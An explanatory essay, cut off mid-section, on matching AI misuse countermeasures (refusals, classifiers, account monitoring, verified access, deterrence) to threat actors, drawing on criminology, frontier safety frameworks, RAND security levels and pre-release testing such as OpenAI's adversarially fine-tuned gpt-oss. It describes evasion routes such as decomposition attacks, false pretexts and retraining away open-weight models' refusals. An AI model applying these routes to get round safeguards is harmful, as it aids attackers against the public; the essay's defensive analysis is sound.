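# Matching AI misuse countermeasures to the motives and capabilities of different actors

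## Actor types, motives and the four controls

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. Criminals have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to automate fraud and write malicious software. To prevent misuse, the companies that build these models train them to decline harmful requests, watch accounts for signs of abuse, limit some abilities to approved customers, and sometimes report users to the police.

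A *threat actor* is a person, group or state that tries to use AI to cause harm. Threat actors differ widely in what they want and what deters them. A thief wants money and wants to avoid prison. A zealot may want to kill many people. A lone attacker with a grievance may not expect to survive the attack, while a spy service officer is paid a salary and has little to fear from foreign courts. All of them can open an account with the same company and use the same model as millions of people with ordinary purposes. Should the safeguards around that model treat these actors differently, and which safeguards work against which actors?

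The right control for an actor depends partly on *uplift*, meaning how much more harm the actor can do with an AI model than with the means they already have. A spy service that employs skilled programmers may only work faster, whereas a novice may gain a new ability. The choice also depends on how a control affects legitimate users, because much of the relevant knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask about the same virus in the same words.

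### Crime as a choice

In criminology, the *rational choice* perspective, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke set out in *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986), treats an offender as someone who weighs what a crime will bring against the effort and danger it involves. (Economists calculate the danger as the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it.) This judgement may be hasty, or distorted by anger or poor information, but it still responds to circumstances. A burglar who hears a dog, for example, will often try another house. Cornish and Clarke also held that analysis should begin with a particular crime, because burglary and credit-card fraud present different obstacles, even to one person who commits both. On that view, the type of offender matters mainly because it helps a defender judge the effort, danger and reward involved.

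*Routine activity theory*, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, holds that a crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present, whatever the offender's character. Cohen and Felson used this to explain why burglary rose in the United States after the Second World War even as people grew richer. More homes stood empty during the day, and they held lighter, more valuable goods. An AI model can give skills to people who had only the motive, but the company that runs it can also act as a guardian because it can see some of the preparation for a crime as it happens.

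Clarke drew the practical conclusion, which he called *situational crime prevention*. A defender changes the situation so that the crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward, rather than trying to reform offenders. (Cornish and Clarke later added reducing provocations and removing excuses.) A steering lock raises the effort of stealing a car, a camera raises the risk, and a phone that its owner can disable remotely is worth less to a thief. The same approach applies fairly easily to AI. A model that declines to write a scam message raises the effort, reviewing accounts raises the risk, and a bank that holds a suspicious transfer for a day lowers the reward, whichever tool the scammer used.

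The standing objection is *displacement*, the idea that a blocked actor moves to another tool, target or method and total harm stays the same. For conventional crime, the strong form of this objection has not held up well. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures in 2009 and found displacement in about a quarter of their observations. About as often, they found that crime also fell beyond the protected places or targets. Committed political groups appear harder to discourage. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings, but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased.

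An actor blocked by one AI model can turn to an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download, run and alter beyond its developer's control. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the holder of such a model can switch off its filters and retrain away its safety behaviour in private. Zhang also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. An older or weaker model is probably good enough for a fraudulent email, but it may not be for work at the edge of an expert's ability, where a refusal by the leading models could still matter a good deal.

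### Intent, capability and organisation

Analysts of terrorism and war commonly treat a threat as intent combined with capability. The political scientist J. David Singer wrote this as a multiplication in 1958, so there is no threat if either is zero. That rules out the many people who wish to harm others but lack the means, and the many laboratories that have the means but no wish to do harm. AI mostly affects capability. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) predicted that AI would lower the cost of attacks by doing work that used to require human labour and expertise, so more actors could carry them out. If that is right, defenders can no longer assume that people who intend harm but lack skill pose no threat.

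A group can divide the work, pool money and recruit a specialist, but an intelligence service can intercept its messages and payments or infiltrate it through new recruits. A lone actor leaves fewer such traces but has only one person's skills. Many lone attackers disclose their violent intent to others before acting, which threat-assessment specialists call *leakage*, but they may tell a relative or an internet forum rather than anyone who is watching for it. An AI model can stand in for the specialist a lone actor could never have recruited, but it creates a record of the conversation that the specialist would not have kept.

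An *actor type* is a class of threat actors who share either a motive or a form of organisation. Discussions of AI misuse usually cover four types: profit-seekers, ideologues, lone attackers and states. The first two are defined by motive and the last two by organisation. A lone attacker may want money, serve a cause or have a personal grievance. Knowing that an actor is a state suggests a motive, but not reliably. North Korea's hackers, for example, steal cryptocurrency to fund the government, so they are both state actors and profit-seekers.

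Confusing motive with organisation can lead a defender to choose the wrong countermeasure. Motive indicates what an actor hopes to gain and fears to lose, and so whether a smaller reward or a heavier penalty would change their mind. Organisation indicates what they can do and what traces they leave. A policy for "lone attackers" that assumes a suicidal gunman will misjudge a teenager who hacks alone for pocket money, on whom the threat of arrest may work very well.

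Some published schemes avoid the confusion by leaving out motive. Zhang profiles attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. RAND, an American research organisation, also ranks attackers in tiers by capacity. Leaving out motive suits Zhang's purpose, which is to state before a model's release whom a test of its dangers should simulate, but it is less useful for deciding whom a prison sentence would deter.

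Computer security practitioners have matched controls to actors for longer than AI companies have. The table below condenses a recent example from Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

| Actor | Motive | Controls that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Money | Logins that resist phishing; prompt repair of exposed services; backups that nobody can alter; divided networks |
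| State-sponsored | Espionage, or a foothold for later use | Checks on suppliers; stronger identity systems; detection of abnormal login tokens and network lookups |
| Insider | Grievance, money or error | Minimal access rights, with regular review; monitoring; tools that stop data leaving |
| Hacktivist | Ideology | Keeping services running under attack; exposing fewer systems |
| Automated or AI-assisted | Whatever the operator wants | Limits on the defender's own AI agents; detection by behaviour |

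Darapaneni and colleagues matched controls to actors using their judgement from practice, not an experiment. The matches are plausible, and they show that different actors can call for different spending. Backups, for example, help a lot against extortion but do nothing against a spy who only wants to read data. The table also mixes different kinds of category, since "insider" describes a person's position, which may go with any of several motives or none, and "AI-assisted" describes a tool. More importantly for AI companies, every control in the table is applied by the organisation under attack, not by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that supplies the attacker's tools.

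*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014) makes the opposite case in a much-quoted joke, suggesting that there is little need to distinguish between actors. Its table lists three adversaries: a former partner, organised criminals, and the Israeli intelligence service Mossad. Strong passwords deal with the former partner, and adding some common sense deals with the criminals. Against Mossad, the suggested remedies include "magical amulets". The serious point is that capability matters far more than motive, and that a control which stops most people will not stop a determined state. That is fair for a private person choosing a password. A large AI company has more resources and can see an attacker's requests, so its position against a state is weak but not hopeless.

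### The four controls

A *refusal* is a model's trained habit of declining a harmful request. Many companies add a *misuse classifier*, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden area. Both can work from the text alone, so they work immediately, even on a new, anonymous account, and treat thieves, zealots and spies the same way. Relying on the text can also let users evade them by inventing a respectable reason for asking or splitting a harmful project into questions that each look innocent.

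*Account monitoring* is the review of an account's behaviour over many exchanges, which can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from one question about network vulnerabilities, but a lot from fifty questions that follow the course of a break-in. Monitoring can therefore catch a project split across requests that each look innocent, as long as they come from the same account. However, it works only after a pattern has formed, and a banned user may open another account.

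*Verified access*, which companies often call trusted access, is a tier that gives stronger or less restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. It requires information from outside the conversation, such as a user's passport, employer or professional licence. Good checks can keep out a thief with no credentials, but they are less effective against someone with real credentials who gives a false purpose.

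The last control is *deterrence*. The strategist Glenn Snyder, writing about nuclear war around 1960, distinguished two forms. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it likely to fail or require too much money or effort, while *deterrence by punishment* threatens a penalty afterwards. Refusals, monitoring and access tiers all deter by denial when would-be offenders know about them, so deterrence as a separate control mostly adds punishment. Punishment requires a person whom some authority can identify and reach, and who has something to lose, so an account's name or history is not enough.

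Actors differ most sharply on that last condition. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of attackers who might plant hidden behaviours in AI models, lists what each would face if discovered. An insider would face criminal prosecution, a terrorist would face prosecution or military retaliation, and a nation state would face diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. The insider is the easiest to punish, because they have a known identity and a job to lose. Penalties against a state may never affect the officer who carried out the attack. A criminal sentence cannot deter someone who intends to die in the attack, though the fear of being arrested first, and so failing, may still have some effect.

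An open-weight model's refusals can remain after it is downloaded, until someone trains them away. Monitoring and access tiers no longer work on a downloaded copy because they depend on the developer's servers. Punishment does not depend on the model, which is one reason to keep it among the controls even where it reaches few people.

These controls also assume that the danger comes from a customer. Misuse covers two quite different dangers. Weak actors can gain destructive abilities, as when a small group becomes able to make a biological weapon. Powerful actors can gain still more power over others, as when a government uses AI to watch a whole population or the head of an AI company uses it to seize political control. Brundage and colleagues warned of both dangers in 2018, writing that AI could let more people carry out attacks and could automate surveillance and propaganda, especially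 in authoritarian states.

Controls on customers bear mainly on the first danger. A government that runs the system, or a chief executive with authority over it, can order the refusals removed without stealing anything. The remedies for that are more often transparency, law and divided authority inside the company. Refusal training still helps somewhat, because a leader who wants a special version of the model without refusals has to go through a process that other people can guard. But it would do little against routine abuses such as closer surveillance of dissidents. States can pose either danger. The four controls apply to a spy who signs up under a false name, as they do to any other customer, but when the same state uses its own model at home, none of them applies except, perhaps, foreign sanctions.

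### Three positions

On one view, safeguards should be the same for everyone and grow stricter with the severity of the possible harm, because nobody can reliably read intent from a message. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, largely takes this view. It accepts that Claude typically cannot check what users claim about themselves, and it recommends imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. If the message asks which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed, most senders are curious or cautious and the facts are easy to find, so naming the combinations to avoid does more good than harm. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. Each answer is therefore a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the message,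 and the types of actor matter only through how common they are among the senders and how much damage they could do.

OpenAI reached a similar view from the failures of ordinary refusal training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model, two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, both asking for the same technical details. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspect. An answer could do the same harm in both cases, and only the impression of the user differed.

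Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to grade the model's answer rather than the user. During training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. Detailed instructions for causing harm score *s* = 0, so they get no reward however helpful they are. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward because *h* is low. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous specifics can score well on both. The team then compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using roughly 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on plainly malicious prompts about the same. The formula does not include the user's identity, but intent keeps a small role in the policy behind it. For example, the model refuses a user who announces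 a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

Later tests suggest that models still do this unevenly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) held the underlying task fixed and varied the intent that the prompt conveyed. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across matched versions of the same task, and small changes in wording could flip the response. These results confirm that stated intent is a poor basis for a safeguard, and they show that severity-based answering is still unreliable for dual-use requests.

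The second position is that messages reveal little about intent, so companies should look for it elsewhere. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the harm in many requests depends on who is asking and why, so any rule based on content alone must refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones. Helping dishonest users is the more dangerous error. In a *decomposition attack*, a user who would be refused help with altering a virus instead asks a series of textbook questions and gets an answer to each.

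Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and setting a verification requirement for each. For example, basic biology might require no verification, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR might require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than two dollars per user. Even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85 per cent of queries. If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing and may get answers they would have been denied.

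Developers can monitor customers' conduct as well as verify their identity. They can check new customers against lists of known fraudsters or suspected terrorists, as banks do, and reduce access for accounts that repeatedly produce suspicious material. There are serious objections to these controls. Linking real names to questions makes surveillance possible and creates a record of secrets that may leak. Requiring certificates that only some countries issue will shut out legitimate scientists, as Wybitul acknowledges. Certificates also show only that a person is trained, and a trained person can have bad intentions.

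The proposal has moved quickly from theory to practice. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described schemes that require authorisation for dual-use capabilities as hypothetical. Zhang reports that by 2026 Anthropic had kept a model named Mythos from public release because of its hacking abilities, and that companies' safety policies provided for limiting some models to verified users. Companies also combine the positions by applying a uniform rule within each tier and different rules between tiers. For example, the version of *Claude's Constitution* on Anthropic's website covers only the company's mainline, general-access models and notes that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

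The third position would put most of the effort outside the model, into policing, physical chokepoints and resilience. Few AI-assisted crimes consist of text alone. A poisoner needs chemicals, a fraudster needs a way to receive money, and a propagandist needs accounts that look genuine. Controls at these points work whichever model the actor used, including a downloaded one, so they deal with displacement better than refusals can. The people who apply them also have more information than a model gets from a user's question. A firm that receives an order for a toxic precursor, for example, can see the order and the buyer. The regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention already takes this approach, restricting dangerous chemicals and their ingredients far more than knowledge of their toxicity.

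Resilience can achieve a lot without identifying anyone. Before the current generation of chatbots, researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering it. The objection to the third position is that some harms cannot be undone or absorbed. Police who arrive after a pathogen has been released are too late, and no domestic police force can arrest a foreign intelligence agency.

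### When a restriction is worth its cost

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a way to decide between these positions case by case. It divides misuse into three stages: an actor obtains the necessary capabilities, uses them to do harm, and then faces (or escapes) the consequences. A defender can intervene at each stage by restricting capabilities, limiting the harm or responding to it. Restrictions at the first stage tend to be blunt because the defender knows least about what the user will do, and nearly all of them also hinder legitimate work. The paper calls this the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*.

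They express it as the product of two ratios. The *value ratio* compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the legitimate uses:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The *targetedness ratio* measures how well the intervention tells them apart, and how hard it hits each:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (effect on the misuses caught ÷ effect on the uses caught)

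The higher the product, the stronger the case for the restriction. A product above 1 means that the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit lost.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 10,000 requests on some topic in biology comes from a would-be attacker, and that a successful misuse does 2,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The value ratio is about 0.2. A filter that stops 80 per cent of misuses and 2 per cent of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 40, if a stop is equally effective on both. The product is 8, so the filter is well worth having. For persuasive emails, suppose the share of bad requests is the same, but a successful misuse does only 50 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. If a filter stops half the scams and 5 per cent of the honest marketing, the product is 0.05, and the filter destroys twenty times as much value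 as it saves.

Anderljung and Hazell discuss their own cases without figures like these. They judge restrictions on capabilities most warranted when the harm is very large, later interventions would not suffice, and a targeted restriction exists. Their strongest case is a drug-discovery program that two researchers altered in 2021 to generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, on a six-year-old laptop, it produced more than 40,000 candidate toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. Society has few defences against such a substance after its release, so limits on access and filters on output look justified. Even so, they expect controls on chemical suppliers to matter more than controls on the software.

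They find *spear phishing*, sending a deceptive message tailored to one victim, harder to restrict. These messages look much like legitimate marketing emails, so preventing a model from writing them would be technically difficult and could noticeably interfere with honest use. They still think some restriction may be warranted, especially one that helps defences later in the chain. They suggest offering advanced language models only through an interface that the developer controls, instead of releasing the model files. In a shorter companion piece, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell say that, in general, developers and policymakers should limit and respond to harm where they can, and restrict capabilities where that is not enough.

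Some measures avoid most of the tradeoff. If a company keeps records that can link an output to an account, the police can use them to find an offender later, and honest users lose little beyond some privacy. Monitoring behaviour across many outputs also improves targeting, since a person who repeatedly asks for suspicious material is more likely to be misusing the model than one who asks once. Anderljung and Hazell add that such monitoring works best when its details stay secret, just as speed cameras work best when drivers do not know where they are. But secrecy can weaken deterrence, which works only on people who know that they might be caught.

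The type of actor affects this calculation in several ways. Groups that seek mass casualties are rare, but they raise the average harm enormously. Fraudsters are common, do less damage each time and are hard to pick out among the many honest users. Displacement reduces the effect on misuse. If a blocked fraudster can finish the job with an open-weight model, the block prevents almost no fraud and still inconveniences honest customers. Similarly, a state with its own programmers can do the work itself if a model refuses. Each of these entries needs an assumption about who is attacking and what they could do without the model. Zhang finds that developers who assess their models before release often leave such assumptions unstated or inconsistent.

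## The attackers that AI companies assume before release

Before releasing a model, a company has to decide which attackers it is worried about. Many large developers publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that commits them to adding certain safeguards or holding a model back if tests show that it has certain dangerous abilities. Zhang read the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of an attacker who might use a model for hacking or for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

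### Who appears in the frameworks

Most companies that describe who might use their models to make weapons start with a beginner. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert", the Abu Dhabi company G42 describes someone with only introductory experience of biology, and OpenAI describes anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's beginner might have an undergraduate science degree and work alone or in a group. Some companies add stronger attackers. Anthropic considers moderately resourced teams with expert backing for new weapons, and Meta's descriptions range from small cells with little skill to a group with extensive resources.

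The descriptions of hackers vary even more. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, imagines a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Google DeepMind refers to well-resourced states. Anthropic does not describe a hacker, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field. Companies also revise these documents at very different rates. When Zhang compared them, Anthropic's and Meta's versions were less than three weeks old, while Magic's dated from July 2024.

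AI companies describe these attackers almost entirely by their skill, education, money or time. They hardly mention motive, apart from an occasional label such as "terrorists", so their descriptions give little guidance on choosing between a ban, an identity check and a report to the police.

The assumed attacker determines what a test has to show. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. A model might reach that threshold by teaching a novice what every virologist knows, but might not by saving a virologist a month of work. The assumed attacker also affects how well a model needs to be protected against theft. Google DeepMind expects the people who would gain most help with biological weapons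 to have low or medium resources, and considers them unlikely to steal a model the way a capable criminal group might. By that reasoning, the risk of biological weapons alone does not justify the most expensive security.

Vague descriptions make such reasoning hard to check. Zhang asks what "well-resourced" means, and whether a tester should give a model five tries at a task or a hundred to match an attacker's time and money. The answer can change the test result. In February 2026 Anthropic said that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme starts with trained staff and laboratories, so a trial with novices would not have resolved this uncertainty.

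### RAND's five levels

In 2024, RAND defined a more exact scale, with five levels of *operational capacity*, to work out how well a company must guard its model files against theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same levels to the theft of research secrets.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
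| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
| 4 | 100, with a range of skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states |

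Each level of attacker has a matching level of security. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model and, with help from security experts, estimated how feasible each was for each level of attacker. A defence against a method belongs to the security level that matches the weakest attacker who could feasibly use that method. Eight methods were probably infeasible for attackers at levels 1 to 3 but feasible for those at level 4 or 5, so a company that expects only criminals can leave out the defences against those eight.

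For research secrets, the first two security levels are ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of data, a programme to catch disloyal staff, and divided networks. Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated rooms that block electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might need government help to take some of these measures. Assuming a level 4 attacker instead of a level 3 one can therefore change how the whole company works.

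A single scale is convenient, but it hides differences between attackers. Level 3 includes ransomware gangs, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees, because a robust defence against any of them takes a similar investment. Grouping them makes sense for setting a security budget but less sense for deterrence, since an employee is much easier to punish than an anonymous gang abroad.

### Six attributes instead of one scale

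Zhang instead proposes scoring an attacker separately on six attributes. The table below gives the tiers from lowest to highest, with Zhang's scores for two invented attackers, a radicalised graduate researcher and a small criminal group.

| Attribute | Tiers | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | 1 prompts a chatbot; 2 runs their own model; 3 builds tools around models; 4 alters models; 5 advances the field | 2 | 3 |
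| Prior domain knowledge | 1 uninformed; 2 aware; 3 educated; 4 skilled; 5 authoritative | 3 | 2 |
| Organisational capacity | 1 individual or tiny cluster; 2 informal group; 3 group with defined roles; 4 central command; 5 lasting institution | 1 | 2 |
| Operational infrastructure | 1 public resources; 2 restricted or institutional access; 3 own dedicated facilities; 4 large, sustained facilities | 2 | 3 |
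| Financial capacity | 1 under $1,000; 2 up to $50,000; 3 up to $1 million; 4 up to $10 million; 5 more | 1 | 3 |
| Time horizon | 1 under a day; 2 up to a week; 3 up to a month; 4 up to six months; 5 longer | 4 | 2 |

The researcher is a microbiologist who works alone, can use a shared university laboratory and has pursued the plan for months. The criminal group is five people who want money quickly and know little about their targets. A company might call both "moderately capable", but the microbiologist already has the relevant knowledge and might use a model to plan, while the criminals would use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Zhang would therefore use planning tasks and trained biologists to test for misuse by the microbiologist, and several sessions of research on targets and attack methods to test for misuse by the criminals.

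The scoring is less exact than it looks, because two of the scores don't match Zhang's descriptions of the attackers. Zhang puts the microbiologist in tier 2 for technical sophistication, which means running one's own model, but describes someone with little experience beyond ordinary chatbots, which would be tier 1. The criminals score 3 for infrastructure, which means owning it, but Zhang describes them as renting it. If the designer of the scheme can mis-score invented attackers, testers at different companies will probably disagree about how to score real ones.

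The evidence behind the tiers is also uneven. It is fairly good for money. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. For time, Zhang combines records of how long terrorists planned with figures on how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed (a median of 14 days in 2025). Zhang acknowledges that the hacking figures leave out the preparation before a break-in.

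Because the attributes leave out motive, every score could stay the same if the microbiologist wanted a ransom instead of serving a cause.

### From an assumed attacker to an estimate of risk

A description of an attacker is more useful when a company can use it in calculations. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this. It presents a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, for an AI assistant that runs on the developer's servers. The assumed attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

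The company first pays skilled testers to get past its refusals and classifiers and obtain answers to a list of harmful requests. It records how long each answer takes. When a tester would have been banned, the company adds the time a real attacker would have lost, because enforcing the ban would slow the experiment down. Experts then estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Trials that compare novices with and without AI can inform some of these estimates.

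The yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how attackers' persistence varies. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The company calculates *R* with no assistant and again with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

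Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose that a novice needs *r* answers, could get *Q* of them per day from an unguarded assistant, and spends *E*(*r*) days evading the safeguards. Then

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

so the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some novices will give up before then.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten novices a year try to cause a disaster, and that five give up after 30 days and five after 90. Without AI, those who give up after 30 days have no chance of succeeding, and those who last 90 days have a 1 per cent chance each. An unguarded assistant raises these chances to 1 and 5 per cent, so the expected number of disasters rises from 0.05 to 0.3 a year. Now suppose that evading safeguards takes up half of every novice's time. Ninety days of effort then achieve what 45 would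 have achieved without safeguards, giving a chance of perhaps 2 per cent, and 30 days achieve almost nothing. The expected number falls to 0.1 a year. The safeguards therefore reduce the disasters added by the assistant from one every four years to one every twenty.

Motive affects this calculation implicitly, because the number of people who try and how long they persist both depend on how much they want the result. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed, so their model does not account for people who never try because they fear arrest. To include this deterrent effect, a company would have to estimate separately how much it reduces *a*.

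Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and say it suits slow projects better than harms that take only a few answers. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit after the safeguards failed completely, leaving time to repair the safeguards. A skilled team might need much less than that. The argument also depends on testers being better at evading safeguards than the attackers they represent. A company can probably hire people who outperform novices, but matching a major intelligence service would be much harder.

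Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) cover stronger attackers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine hacking scenarios, each combining one of RAND's levels with a target and a method, such as a level 3 gang that holds a small firm's data to ransom. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. This makes it easier to see what a control is for. Arrests can reduce the number of attackers, bans can reduce the number of attempts, refusals lower the chance of success, and backups limit the damage.

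AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most for level 1 phishing. Uplift showed no clear relation to the attacker's level. In the other two, level 5 espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell, perhaps partly because of how the team produced its estimates. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the rest, the team used a language model playing five different experts. Where both made estimates, the humans predicted far larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The estimates are also for an attacker with unrestricted access to the AI models of October 2025, which were much weaker than those available now.

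### The hard case: gpt-oss

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so it has to judge attackers correctly before release. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI made altered versions of the larger model before release to simulate what a determined attacker might do with it.

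Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test, assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, strong technical infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. The attacker could retrain an existing model but could not build an equally good one from scratch. On Zhang's scale, this attacker is in tier 4 for both technical sophistication and money, far above the novices in most frameworks.

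The altered model refused almost nothing. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold. The altered model scored one point better than o3 on one of four tests and worse on the other three, and it fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it did not reach High in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged that the release would add little danger and went ahead.

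METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR recommended stating what the simulated attacker could afford and do, which Wallace and colleagues did. It also recommended publishing clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders therefore know which attacker OpenAI simulated, but not how well that attacker would have had to perform to stop the release.

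METR also points out that OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider someone with greater resources, such as a biology start-up that extensively retrained the model and then published the result. A novice could download that improved version without the skills needed to make it. Similarly, people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, so users don't have to remove the refusals themselves. An attacker's skill is therefore a poor guide to which model they can use.

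A test that compares each new model with existing ones can also miss a large increase in danger if it builds up over several releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. But withholding a model achieves little when an equally capable one is already available.

Open-weight models have improved greatly since then. The best now come from Chinese companies, and in late 2026 they trail the leading closed models by some months. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its hosted products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year in biology, as they do in general ability, some have probably reached that level by now. Yet Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published any description of the attackers they worry about.

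### Who can switch to a downloaded model

Small models are cheap to run. The smaller gpt-oss model works on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger one fits on a single specialised processor, which Zhang prices at roughly $40,000, though users can also rent one. The strongest open-weight models need more hardware.

Profit-seekers can switch away from hosted models most easily, although monitoring can still catch those who stay for convenience. A lone attacker can use an open-weight model that someone else has altered, and no company then has a record of the conversation. The attacker still has to do the physical work, and an older model may give worse help with it. An ideological group is in much the same position unless it recruits a machine-learning specialist, who could retrain a model for its purpose. A state can retrain an open-weight model or build its own, so restrictions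 on hosted models can mainly deny it the use of the most advanced systems.

Displacement weakens the case for restrictions. In the invented example above, suppose that a downloadable model gave the five most persistent novices a 4 per cent chance of success each and the other five none. The expected number of disasters would then be 0.2 a year however well a company guarded its own assistant. An unguarded assistant would raise that to 0.3, so safeguards could prevent at most 0.1 a year, half as much as before. In general, restrictions on a hosted model can prevent only the harm it would add to what the best available download already makes possible.

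That calculation assumes that every novice finds the download and manages to use it. Some will not, so hosted safeguards will prevent somewhat more than the calculation suggests. Even when an attacker needs abilities that only the leading models have, a restriction mostly gives defenders time to repair software, screen orders for dangerous materials or prepare treatments before a comparable model is free to download.

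## Profit-seekers: a data-extortion ring and a network of fake dating apps

Although profit-seekers can switch to downloaded models, many still use hosted ones. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including two that used Claude to make money. A data-extortion ring demanded large payments from companies, while a network of fake dating apps took small payments from many more people. Anthropic can see what its customers asked Claude to do, but much less of what they did elsewhere. It also picked these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse.

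### The extortion ring

ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. The FBI warns in *ShinyHunters* (2026) that the group often takes millions of customer records at once. Anthropic found several clusters of accounts that it suspects belong to affiliates of the group, and it tracks them together as GTG-50014. These users had their own tools and seemed to work separately, but they all followed the same steps from stolen login details to extortion.

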